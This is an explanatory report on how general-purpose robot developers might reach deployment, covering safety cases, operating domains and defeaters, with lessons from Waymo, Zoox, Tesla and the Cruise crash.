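# Deployment strategies for general-purpose robots and what a safety case requires under each

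## General-purpose robots, safety cases and the three routes to deployment

A general-purpose robot carries out many different tasks on instruction, in places nobody specifically programmed it for. Factory robots have existed for decades, but most repeat a fixed movement behind a fence. The newer machines take a request such as "clear the table" and generate the movements from camera images. Developers want to put them in homes, offices and warehouses. According to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from the Physical AI Safety Institute, at least two companies had promised to ship robots to homes that year.

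Suppose a firm has a robot that tidies kitchens. It clears most tables but sometimes freezes or drops a glass, and it has never hurt anyone in the firm's test kitchen. The firm can test for two more years or put the robot in customers' homes now, perhaps with an employee watching through the cameras. Waiting costs money, and a test kitchen may never produce the situations that arise in real homes. If the firm deploys now, customers and their children will be near the robot when its rarer failures first appear. Whether either choice is defensible depends on what the firm can show about the robot, which depends on how the robot learned to clear a table.

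### How a robot learns a task

The robot's learned controller, called a policy in research papers, is a trained model that turns camera images, other sensor readings and instructions into movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works, most of them on one family of controllers, which are built roughly as follows. Developers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, so it can tell a mug from a bowl. Human operators then perform the task by controlling the robot from a distance (teleoperation), while the system records the images, the robot's joint positions and the operators' commands. Developers then train the model until it reproduces the operators' movements when it receives the same images and instruction.

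The controller can be written as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability it assigns to a short run of future movements, Aₜ, given oₜ, which consists of the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state at time t. The expression has no term for harm. At this stage, training favours movements that resemble the operator's. Some developers add a later stage in which the robot practises and training favours actions that turned out better than expected. One such method, RECAP, roughly halved the failure rate on its hardest tasks, which included folding laundry and making espresso, but that rate counts failures at the task and does not measure harm.

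Physical Intelligence trained its π0 controller on about 10,000 hours of teleoperated recordings, and Nvidia trained GR00T N1.7 on 20,000 hours of first-person human video, according to Kadam and Parsa. Much of the training data has little to do with the robot that will do the work. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who founded the safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, give the example of π0.5, a later controller that can work in kitchens and bedrooms it has never encountered. Recordings from other robots, web images with questions and answers, and hand-written labels for subtasks made up 97.6% of its training examples.

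Robots perform well in tests but are still some way from dependable. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts typical published success rates at around 80% to 90% in controlled benchmarks. At 90%, a robot clearing thirty dishes will get about three wrong, if each dish counts as one task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes today's most capable controllers for handling objects as covering only a small fraction of the behaviours that general-purpose use requires. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some controllers with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

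### Training data and safety evidence

A robot's success rate, however high, does not measure how often it causes harm. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, distinguish failing at a task from failing at safety. Their example is a robot that must move a desk lamp whose cord is looped round the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot leaves the lamp alone, it fails at the task, but the pitcher stays on the table. The opposite case, in which a robot completes its task but endangers someone, is more troubling. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, mention a robot that hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, or serves peanuts to someone with an allergy. Either robot may have done exactly what somebody asked.

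The training data provide even less evidence. If the firm owns a million recordings of operators clearing cups, and one cup in 100,000 holds hot tea with a toddler in reach, the recordings contain about ten such moments. In each of them, with luck, the operator noticed the child and acted sensibly, but that doesn't show what the firm's controller would do. The firm may not even have ten examples, because developers, as Sinha and colleagues observe, mostly gather expert recordings of successful outcomes, and gathering a fair sample of dangerous ones could put people in harm's way.

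Safety evidence has to concern the finished machine, either what the controller does in conditions that bear on harm or what the hardware can do, such as how hard the arm can push. It also has to be independent of the material used to develop the controller. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, ask developers to keep three datasets separate: one for building the model, one for choosing between candidate versions, and one for verification. The verification data stays independent of the development team and is used only after that team considers the model fit for release. It should also be deliberately hard, with far more fog and half-hidden objects than on an average day. Paterson and colleagues wrote for components such as road-sign detectors and say that large generative models were not their main concern, but the reason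 for the separation also applies to robots.

Training data still matter to the safety case. Paterson and colleagues want developers to show that the data are relevant to the intended setting, complete, accurate and balanced. This supports a claim that the data were good enough for the controller to learn the right behaviour, but only trials of the controller can establish whether it did.

### Deployment and the operating domain

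Deployment here means operating a robot around people other than the developer's own test staff, whether or not anyone has bought the robot. A free pilot in a warehouse counts, as does a trial in an engineer's home if the engineer's family lives there.

*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, by Osborne and Hawkins, starts from the principle that safety can be demonstrated only in a defined context. For a deployed robot, that context is the operating domain: the stated places, people, objects, tasks and conditions for which the developer claims safety.

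The idea is most familiar from self-driving cars. Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, quote the standard car definition, which covers operating conditions such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the international standard ISO 34503 sorts a car's conditions into scenery, environment and dynamic elements. Even for cars, a geographic boundary is far from enough. Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, list objects, events, manoeuvres and faults that a developer must also consider. But because a car's only job is to drive, its definition can mostly leave the job unstated.

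A kitchen robot's operating conditions cannot be defined by its surroundings alone, because the danger can change with the request even when the room, the light and the people stay the same. Carrying a cup past a laptop is harmless only if the cup is empty. A metal cup is fine in the sink but hazardous in the microwave. "Clean the kitchen" carries an unspoken condition that the robot will not mix bleach with ammonia. Alt and colleagues add that safety for cars centres on avoiding contact, whereas most physical work consists of contact, so the robot's developer has to specify which contacts are acceptable and with what.

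For this reason Osborne and Hawkins define three things together: the elements of the surroundings, what the system can do on its own, and the scenarios that arise when it does so. A change to any one means checking the other two. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, illustrate the level of detail needed with a robot that delivers parcels round an office. The domain description has to include what the doors are made of, because a laser scanner may fail to detect a translucent door. The robot cannot load its own parcels, so they specify that a person does it. For a shuttle bus among pedestrians they would list children and adults separately. Too much detail is also a problem, because the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

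Ryan and McDermid raise a deeper objection, which is that people write the domain in human categories, while a trained model may divide up the world differently. They show a mural that an image recogniser labelled as a bus. In a kitchen, engineers might list "drinking glasses" as one item, while the controller can handle tinted tumblers but fumbles clear ones. Ryan and McDermid propose probing the model to find the limits of what it can handle, but they are unsure how feasible that is. Until someone works out how to do this, the written domain describes what the firm intends to cover, and trials have to establish how much of it the controller actually covers.

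### A safety case for moving cups

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its parts. A claim asserts a property, for example that a train is safe. Evidence is the facts that bear on the claim, and an argument connects the two. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. In an example from *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), the claim is that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that the air higher up may be unexpectedly turbulent.

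"Acceptably" implies that some danger will remain. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and calls the risk that remains after all the safety measures are in place "residual risk". Somebody has to decide how much residual risk is reasonable before the argument can begin.

Here is a miniature case for one task, with invented details.

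| Part | Moving cups from table to sink |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Home kitchens with a level, dry floor; empty cups of plastic, china or glass; adults may be present, children and pets may not |
| Claim | Within this domain, the robot injures people no more often than the limit the firm has set |
| Argument | Injury could come from a blow by the arm or from broken glass; the arm is too slow and weak to hurt an adult, and after a breakage the robot stops and calls for help |
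| Evidence | Force measurements on the arm; trials of the finished controller in kitchens that supplied no training data, with clear glasses, cups at the table's edge and people reaching across |
| Defeater | Someone leaves hot tea in a cup |

The defeater falls outside the domain as written, but the robot will still encounter it because customers leave tea in cups. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the firm two options. It can refute the defeater, or accept that it holds and change the argument or the machine. To refute it, the firm could try to show in trials that the gripper senses the extra weight before the cup leaves the table. If the trials don't show this, the robot will already be holding the tea when it detects the mistake, and its usual abrupt stop may be the wrong response. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water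 stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller took the liquid's motion into account, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. So the firm might need a gentler stop, which has to begin earlier. Or it might ask the customer to confirm that the cups are empty, but customers who confirm without looking would then be another defeater.

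The case is incomplete until the firm has either dismissed each defeater or openly accepted it as a residual doubt. People who want their robot to be safe find it hard to think of reasons why it isn't. To counter this confirmation bias, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter safety cases, recommends searching for defeaters and recording them.

A certificate of compliance, unlike a safety case, records that an assessor checked a product against a published standard and found that it met the requirements. The standard for personal-care robots, ISO 13482, covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to pets and property. Alt and colleagues judge, however, that existing standards mainly address mechanical danger and aim to prevent collisions with critical force. A robot could pass every such test and still mix bleach with ammonia. If the robot's domain includes cleaning, its safety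 case has to address that hazard, whether or not a standard mentions it. A firm can cite a certificate in its safety case as evidence about the arm's force. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) explains that regulators often require a safety case before they will certify a complex system.

### Three routes

Developers can reach deployment in three broad ways, which differ in what happens before the first outsider stands next to the robot.

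On the test-first route, the firm collects data and tests in laboratories and simulation until it judges the robot ready, before deploying it. Waymo's driverless taxis are only a partial precedent, because Waymo also tested for years on public roads with its own specialists in the cars. That testing already counts as deployment in this report because the cars operated among other road users.

The restricted-site route starts early, with a few tasks at workplaces that keep people away from the robot or train them to work near it, and expands from there. Nuclear decommissioning is an unusually strict example. Mulvana, Hawkins and Osborne (2024) worked through a safety case for the initial design of a robotic glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling nuclear material.

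On the supervised route, the robot works among ordinary people early, while a human operator watches, helps or takes over. The safety case must therefore describe the operator as well as the robot. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to define how responsibility is divided between the two, and if the operator works remotely, the operating domain must include the network connection as well as physical things such as the floor and the cups.

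Firms mix these routes. The kitchen firm could simulate for a year, put its first fifty robots in hotel kitchens with trained staff, and then enter homes with remote operators on duty. Each step changes the people, the tasks or the supervision, so it needs its own safety argument.

Much of the disagreement between supporters of the routes is about whether tests predict behaviour in the field. Sinha and colleagues hold that a safety case must rely on offline evaluation, because searching for harm in the real world is unsafe, slow and costly. They see making offline tests trustworthy as the central challenge. A developer who thinks this can be done has good reason to delay deployment. A developer who gives more weight to the controllers that failed after small scene changes will suspect that two more years in a test kitchen would mostly improve the robot's performance in that kitchen.

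They also disagree about how much experience is enough. If a robot fumbles three dishes a night, the problem will show up in the first week. If a failure happens once in 100,000 cups, one kitchen using thirty cups a night needs about nine years to handle that many, while a thousand homes need less than four days. This speed is the great attraction of early deployment, but the objection is that the rare failure may scald a child in one of those homes.

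Early deployment is much easier to defend if something limits the harm when the controller fails. Candidates include the human operator, a weak and slow arm, and a runtime monitor, which is a separate component that checks the controller during operation and can stop or override it. Supporters of early deployment cannot assume that stopping is safe, as the spilled water example shows.

Costs and law affect all of these decisions. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects the market to deal with ordinary failures, because nobody will buy a robot that fails one time in five. It worries about controllers that do well in tests and then cause unexpected harm. Alt and colleagues are less confident in markets, even where the harm is obvious, and cite workplace technologies that severely injured many workers before regulation caught up. A firm choosing between two more years of testing and a launch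 this spring will consider salaries, operators' wages and the sales it might lose to a rival. How much it also considers the risk of a rare injury depends a good deal on who would have to pay for one.

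## How autonomous driving firms reached driverless service

Self-driving car companies faced the kitchen firm's choice several years earlier. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, took eleven years to open a driverless taxi service to the public. Zoox, an Amazon company, reached driverless service after driving far fewer miles and relying much more on calculation. Tesla sold cars to ordinary drivers, had them supervise the software, and used recordings from their cars to improve it. All three companies now carry passengers without a driver in the car, but they have published very different amounts of evidence that this is safe.

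### Waymo's trained drivers

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo enters a new place. Employees first drive the cars by hand. Next, the software drives while a trained operator sits in the car, ready to take control. Waymo removes the operator only after a separate review, and then starts with a small area and few trips.

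The middle stage was by far the longest. Waymo had carried passengers around Phoenix since 2017, and in early 2020 only 5% to 10% of its weekly rides there were driverless. By the end of September 2020, its software had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, of which 74,000, or about 1 in 270, were driverless. Waymo opened the driverless service to the public that October (Waymo 2020).

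Waymo meant the human operators in its cars as a temporary safety measure. Its early tests of systems that depended on human intervention convinced the company that a car should not need a driver for any reason. While operators were still necessary, Waymo trained them and ran a programme to manage their fatigue. After they left the cars, remote staff could respond to queries from a car's software or direct the car to pull over, but they could not steer it.

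### Simulation from logs and tests on closed courses

A safety driver makes testing safer but also hides what the developer most wants to know, which is whether the software would have avoided a crash by itself. If a cyclist swerves and the safety driver grabs the wheel, the log contains no crash, but it also doesn't show whether the software would have braked in time or hit the cyclist.

When an operator takes over from the software, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the operator had done nothing, a method it calls counterfactual simulation. If the simulated car hits a cyclist, for example, Waymo counts the event as a predicted collision and estimates how severe the injury would have been. Adding up these events over many miles gives an estimate of how often the car would have crashed without an operator. Webb and colleagues consider this method highly credible because the software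 drove for almost the whole trip.

Waymo also runs new software on recordings of old trips. This is much cheaper than driving, but the other road users in a recording were reacting to the old software. If the new version brakes earlier, the recorded car behind will hit the Waymo car unless the simulator makes that driver react plausibly. Waymo therefore needs a model of how people respond, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge that such models are uncertain, especially for pedestrians and cyclists.

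Closed courses help with both problems. Waymo can stage dangerous situations there without endangering the public and check the simulator's assumptions, such as whether the real car stops as quickly as the simulated one. Simulation provides scale, and real driving tests whether the simulated results are credible. Webb and colleagues conclude that neither is enough by itself for a confident decision.

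Some situations are too rare for either kind of testing to produce in useful numbers, so Waymo simulates them. It has thousands of scenarios in which another road user does something dangerous and only immediate braking or steering can prevent a crash. Waymo bases them on crash databases, studies of ordinary driving and its own logs. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo runs each candidate version of the software through the scenarios for its intended operating domain and totals the collisions and serious injuries. Waymo compares the results with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. This is a harder standard than the average driver, who is sometimes impaired or distracted.

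### The safety case and the twelve criteria

By 2023 Waymo had most of these methods and wanted a formal argument that they were sufficient. Favarò and colleagues set out its approach that year, dividing hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards, such as a blind spot between sensors, come from the vehicle's design. Behavioural hazards, such as passing too close to a cyclist, come from how the vehicle drives. In-service operational hazards, such as a stranger getting into the car, come from running a taxi service. Waymo needs criteria for deciding whether the residual risk in each group is acceptable.

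As part of this approach, reviewers also check whether the safety case's argument and evidence are credible, and whether staff carried out the procedures that the argument relies on. Favarò and colleagues call their work a methods paper, so outsiders can read how Waymo builds its safety case but cannot inspect the case itself.

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a new configuration of its cars and software.

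| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have traced each hazard to its causes and reduced risks that exceed the target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how bad the result would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test attached to each requirement, and the risk from any it fails |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance in emergencies that others cause, against the attentive-driver model |
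| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in test scenarios and in driving |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour close to pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how fast engineers are still discovering new ones |
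| Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, judged by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", with a deadline for resolving each |
| Field safety | Monitoring for new hazards after release, including the power to suspend service |

Several of these criteria concern the company's work more than the car's driving. A release can perform well in simulation and still fail because the company has not finished analysing its bugs. The discovery rate under high-severity assessment is useful to any developer. If engineers find a new kind of dangerous scenario every week, their list of such scenarios is far from complete, however well the car handles the ones already on it.

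Waymo relies on judgment, not a formula, to combine the twelve results. The specialist responsible for each method writes a report, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and a board of executives decides. The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, or cap the miles that the fleet may drive. A cap limits the number of injuries if the predicted injury rate is too low. For example, if Waymo predicts one injury per million miles and allows 100,000 miles, the expected number of injuries is 0.1, or one if the true rate is ten times higher.

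The 2025 paper describes what Waymo measures but leaves out the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on the measures first and then on minimum targets. Different people run the tests and write the safety case, which gives some protection against wishful thinking, but all of them work for Waymo. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, consider company disclosures of this kind too limited and propose that third parties test the cars without relying on knowledge of how they work inside.

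### Waymo's crash record

Approval is based on predictions. *Safe to Deploy*, Waymo's public summary of its approval criteria, says the company later checks those predictions against crash data. Waymo reports that this data covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
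| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The figures in the first row work out to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. The counts include every crash of that severity involving a Waymo car, regardless of fault.

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police-recorded crashes in the areas where Waymo operates and official estimates of the miles people drove there. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, leaving out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. That correction is debatable, but without it the human rate falls to about 2.6 injury crashes per million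 miles, and Waymo's rate is still roughly 74% lower.

Outside opinion on robotaxi safety has been mixed. Fortune (February 2026) quoted David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative as saying that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Live in the Future reports that the independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving and found 81% fewer injury crashes. That is very close to Waymo's own figure. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped, so the record applies to that operating domain and not to driving in general.

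The testing also missed some problems. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because faulty software made them run into chains, gates and other barriers. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle. Waymo reported that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact, and the child had minor injuries.

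### Zoox's single figure

Zoox could not copy Waymo's method because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use. In Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), Qi Hommes, who leads Zoox's safety work, says the company relied on analysis and simulation instead of driving a lot of miles. Zoox published its safety case framework in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas.

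The central measure is the predicted number of miles per collision, per injury and per death. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, the company's own text reprinted by CleanTechnica, describes how Zoox estimates it. Engineers simulate scenarios and search for the conditions most likely to cause a collision. The raw crash rate would be meaningless because these scenarios are much more dangerous than ordinary driving, so Zoox weights the results by how often its fleet meets each situation on real roads.

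The estimated number of collisions per mile is Σ fₛpₛ, where fₛ is how often scenario s occurs per mile and pₛ is the share of simulated runs in which the robotaxi crashes. In an invented example, a car cuts in front of the robotaxi once every 100 miles, and the robotaxi hits it in one run out of 10,000, which adds one collision per million miles. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 50,000 miles, and the robotaxi hits the pedestrian in one run out of 100, which adds 0.2 collisions per million miles. The total is 1.2 collisions per million miles.

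Adding a scenario that occurs once in 100 million miles, and in which the robotaxi crashes every time, lowers the estimate to about 826,000 miles per collision, a change of less than 1%. A developer who looked only at the total would hardly notice a situation that the robotaxi cannot handle at all. To address this problem, Zoox keeps a separate set of rare emergencies, many involving pedestrians and cyclists, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as a competent human driver. It also stages scenes on closed courses when they are hard to simulate accurately and seldom appear in driving logs.

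Zoox adds the risk from hardware faults and operations, including mistakes by the remote staff who advise the cars, to the risk from its driving software. Before any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or procedures, it updates the safety case and clears the change only if the combined risk still meets the target. Although Zoox's own vehicle has no steering wheel, the final step before new software drives alone takes place on public roads in retrofitted test vehicles, with human drivers monitoring them from behind the wheel.

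Zoox and Waymo disagree about whether different sources of harm can be added into a single total. Favarò and colleagues, writing for Waymo in 2025, hold that nobody can yet do this fully quantitatively, so Waymo's board has to weigh the criteria by judgement. Hommes told Axios that Zoox does add them all up, and that she believes no one else does. A single figure makes it harder to approve a release that has become more dangerous. But the sum includes quantities that are very hard to estimate, such as how often a tired remote adviser will approve a bad route, and the total looks just as precise when those estimates are poor.

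Zoox derives its safety target from federal crash data, adjusted for the speeds of the roads it uses, and aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers. Outsiders cannot check the arithmetic because, as The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out, the company neither defines "significantly" nor gives the figure its fleet currently reaches. Hommes considers three million miles of driving enough for high confidence in the predictions, which may be true for ordinary collisions. But at Waymo's human benchmark, people would average less than one serious-injury crash over that distance, so the predictions about deaths remain almost untested.

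The Next Web reports that Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 robotaxis three weeks before the framework appeared, after one failed to detect thick smoke in Las Vegas and drove into the scene of a fire. It was the company's fourth software recall in about 13 months. Events like fire scenes barely affect a weighted average, and a separate test set helps only if its designers thought to include them.

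### Tesla's supervised customers

From 2016, Tesla sold cars with cameras and computers intended for eventual self-driving, and customers used the early driving software while remaining responsible for the car. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes the method Tesla presented to investors in 2019. Engineers identified situations that the software handled badly, collected similar examples from customers' cars, retrained the network and sent out the new version. By then Tesla had over a billion miles from cars using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, while Waymo had about 10 million. Tesla's camera equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car, while Waymo's sensors and computers added more than $100,000.

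Tesla's approach is the strongest precedent for putting robots into homes early. Customers paid for the machines, supervised them without pay and supplied a hundred times more data than a rival's professional drivers. But these customers were not trained operators, and the name of Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature did not suggest that it required constant attention. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name in 2024. That October the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating the feature after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in federal records in November 2026. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash, and redactions in the records make the cause hard to determine.

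The data did not produce driverless cars on Tesla's schedule either. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that a million cars would have full self-driving hardware and complete features by mid-2020. The robotaxi service did not open until June 2025, and only in a limited area of Austin. Even after years of supervision by customers, Tesla put an employee in the passenger seat as a safety monitor.

Tesla first removed the monitors on 22 January 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter highly critical of the company. Expansion was slow at first, and Electrek counted only 14 unsupervised cars in June. By October NHTSA (2026) estimated that there were 1,000 Tesla robotaxis, but it did not separate driverless cars from supervised ones. The regulator was then considering a petition alleging that the robotaxis sped in school zones. The Cybercab,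 which Tesla designed as a robotaxi, has also joined the service. According to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026), driverless Cybercabs were operating only in Austin, and four of the eight crashes involved driverless cars.

Motorhead counts 43 crashes across the whole robotaxi service between July 2025 and September 2026, 24 of them involving driverless cars. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles, or about 80,000 miles per reported crash. This rate alone doesn't show that the cars are less safe than human drivers, because companies must report even very minor contact. The Cybercab cases include a pothole at 5 mph and a car hit from behind. The small number of serious injuries doesn't prove that the cars are safe either, because by Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would average only about a third of a serious-injury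 crash over two million miles.

Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. In four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed, and the operator then drove it into something. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would not include the takeovers that went well. Still, these cases show that teleoperation used as a safety measure can introduce a new collision risk, even though it lets a stuck machine continue. Waymo and Zoox avoid this risk by letting remote staff advise the car without driving it.

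By late 2026, Tesla was running a robotaxi service with no employee on board some of its cars, although remote employees sometimes drove them. Tesla publishes crash statistics for its supervised software, but it does not appear to have published a safety case for the robotaxis, so outsiders can count the crashes but cannot tell why Tesla considered the cars ready in January.

### The Cruise crash

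Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco until October 2023. That month a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

In its recall notice, Cruise said the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had tried to pull the car over, out of the lane. Pulling over is a sensible response to many faults, and self-driving companies design their cars to do it. Here it added to the woman's injuries because the software had not registered where she was. A developer who tests only whether a machine avoids collisions will miss this kind of failure, so the tests also have to cover what the machine does after a collision, when its sensors may be damaged or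 someone may be under the wheels.

Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown them everything. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

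Waymo and Zoox rely on field data to correct their predictions, and regulators get most of that data from the companies. A safety case that depends on monitoring after release therefore needs a credible commitment to report the worst events in full. Liu and colleagues cite the Cruise crash among the incidents that eroded public trust in self-driving cars generally, so it also harmed Cruise's competitors.

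### Waymo's argument against a shortcut

Newer companies hope to avoid Waymo's long preparation by using better AI. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network turns raw sensor data into steering commands. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that this approach will not be enough. He said that even the largest models still make things up, and a car cannot go back and try again after an error. Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at the scale on which it operates. He also argued that better AI cannot make up for poor sensors, since a model can't interpret what the sensors don't detect.

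The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Waymo has itself replaced many small specialised models with fewer, larger ones. Waymo objects to a network without enough separate safeguards around it. Thirumalai gave Axios no test results showing how far short the pure systems fell, and his company has an obvious interest in a standard that takes 15 years to meet.

Axios quotes no reply from the three rivals, but Tesla had defended its approach at the 2019 event that Miller describes. It argued that people drive with two eyes and a brain, and that road signs and signals are designed for human vision, so cameras and a sufficiently well-trained network should be able to drive too. Tesla also argued that a network trained on enough unusual situations will handle new ones, while a car that depends on detailed maps will fail when the road changes. Its last argument was that cheaper cars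 mean more cars on the road, which collect more data. Miller objects that cameras handle glare and darkness worse than human eyes do, and that billions of miles of training data have not removed the problem.

Waabi's approach is to improve simulation. Like Waymo, it uses as a simulator a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what will happen next. Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios in *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism in a paired test, which compares how the system drives in simulation and in reality. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, objects to using simulated data both to build such models and to validate them. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of AI-controlled machines, asks where the ground truth is when one AI system tests another. A paired test supplies some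 ground truth, but only for situations that the company has also driven in reality.

Waymo's record shows that its slow method produced a safe taxi service, but it cannot show that a faster method would fail. Tesla has driven less than 1% as many driverless miles as Waymo, too few to show that a faster method works. Whether one does matters especially to robot developers, because their learned controllers resemble Tesla's system more than Waymo's.

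### From cars to robots

Between simulation and driverless service, each of these companies operated in the real setting with its own staff present and able to intervene. For a kitchen robot, the equivalent is an employee in the customer's home within reach of a stop button, or a remote operator with a dependable connection. This supervised stage has to produce evidence as well as protect people. Waymo could learn from a takeover because it could simulate what the car would have done next. A robot firm that records only that an employee stepped in will not know whether the intervention prevented an injury or just a pause. Simulating what would have happened may also be harder for a robot, for example when its gripper is holding a wet glass near a child's hand.

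Much of the release procedure would transfer to robots with few changes. A robot firm could cap the fleet's working hours, release new software to ten homes before a thousand, judge each bug by its worst plausible outcome and keep a separate test set of rare emergencies. It could also have people who did not build the robot write the safety case.

The comparison with human drivers would not transfer to general-purpose robots. Waymo can claim 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers because the police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. For a household task such as carrying tea, hospitals treat the scalds, but no agency counts the cups people carry safely. A robot firm therefore cannot calculate an ordinary person's rate of accidents per cup, and has to justify its limit on injuries in some other way.

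Cars also had one task and a shared set of rules. Waymo can turn traffic law into test requirements, and other road users mostly follow the same law, which makes them easier to model. There is no comparable law for how a robot and people should share a kitchen. Waymo's library of scenarios took more than a decade to build and covers only driving. A robot that cooks, cleans and lifts boxes would need new scenarios for each activity, and the logs from one would be of limited help with the others.

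Ownership may matter as much as any of this. Webb and colleagues stress that Waymo keeps control of its cars, expands gradually and can detect and correct problems quickly, and they contrast this with selling a product to consumers. Its on-call engineers can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour. A firm that sells robots to households could claim the same protection only if its customers had agreed to let it switch off a machine they own, and if the machine could stop safely no matter what it was holding.

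## The case for collecting data and simulating before deployment

Tesla could collect driving data from its customers for years because the cars were worth buying even with the self-driving software switched off. A robot that can't yet do housework has no comparable use. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, told the newsletter Understanding AI that this is a "chicken-and-egg problem". A robot has to do some useful work before deployment can supply good data, and making it useful probably takes a lot of data. Developers therefore need a way to collect data at scale before they have a product.

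Pathak's argument is about how a company gets to robots that work mostly on their own, and it allows for deployment after that point. Such robots could record training data while doing paid work, and the company with the best robots would then collect the best data and extend its lead.

His reasoning is commercial and would hold even if robots could not hurt anyone. The safety argument comes from Sinha and colleagues, who support offline evaluation on the grounds that looking for harm in the real world is itself unsafe. To field-test whether its robot keeps hot tea away from toddlers, the kitchen firm would have to let the robot carry hot tea near toddlers, and a failure could scald a child.

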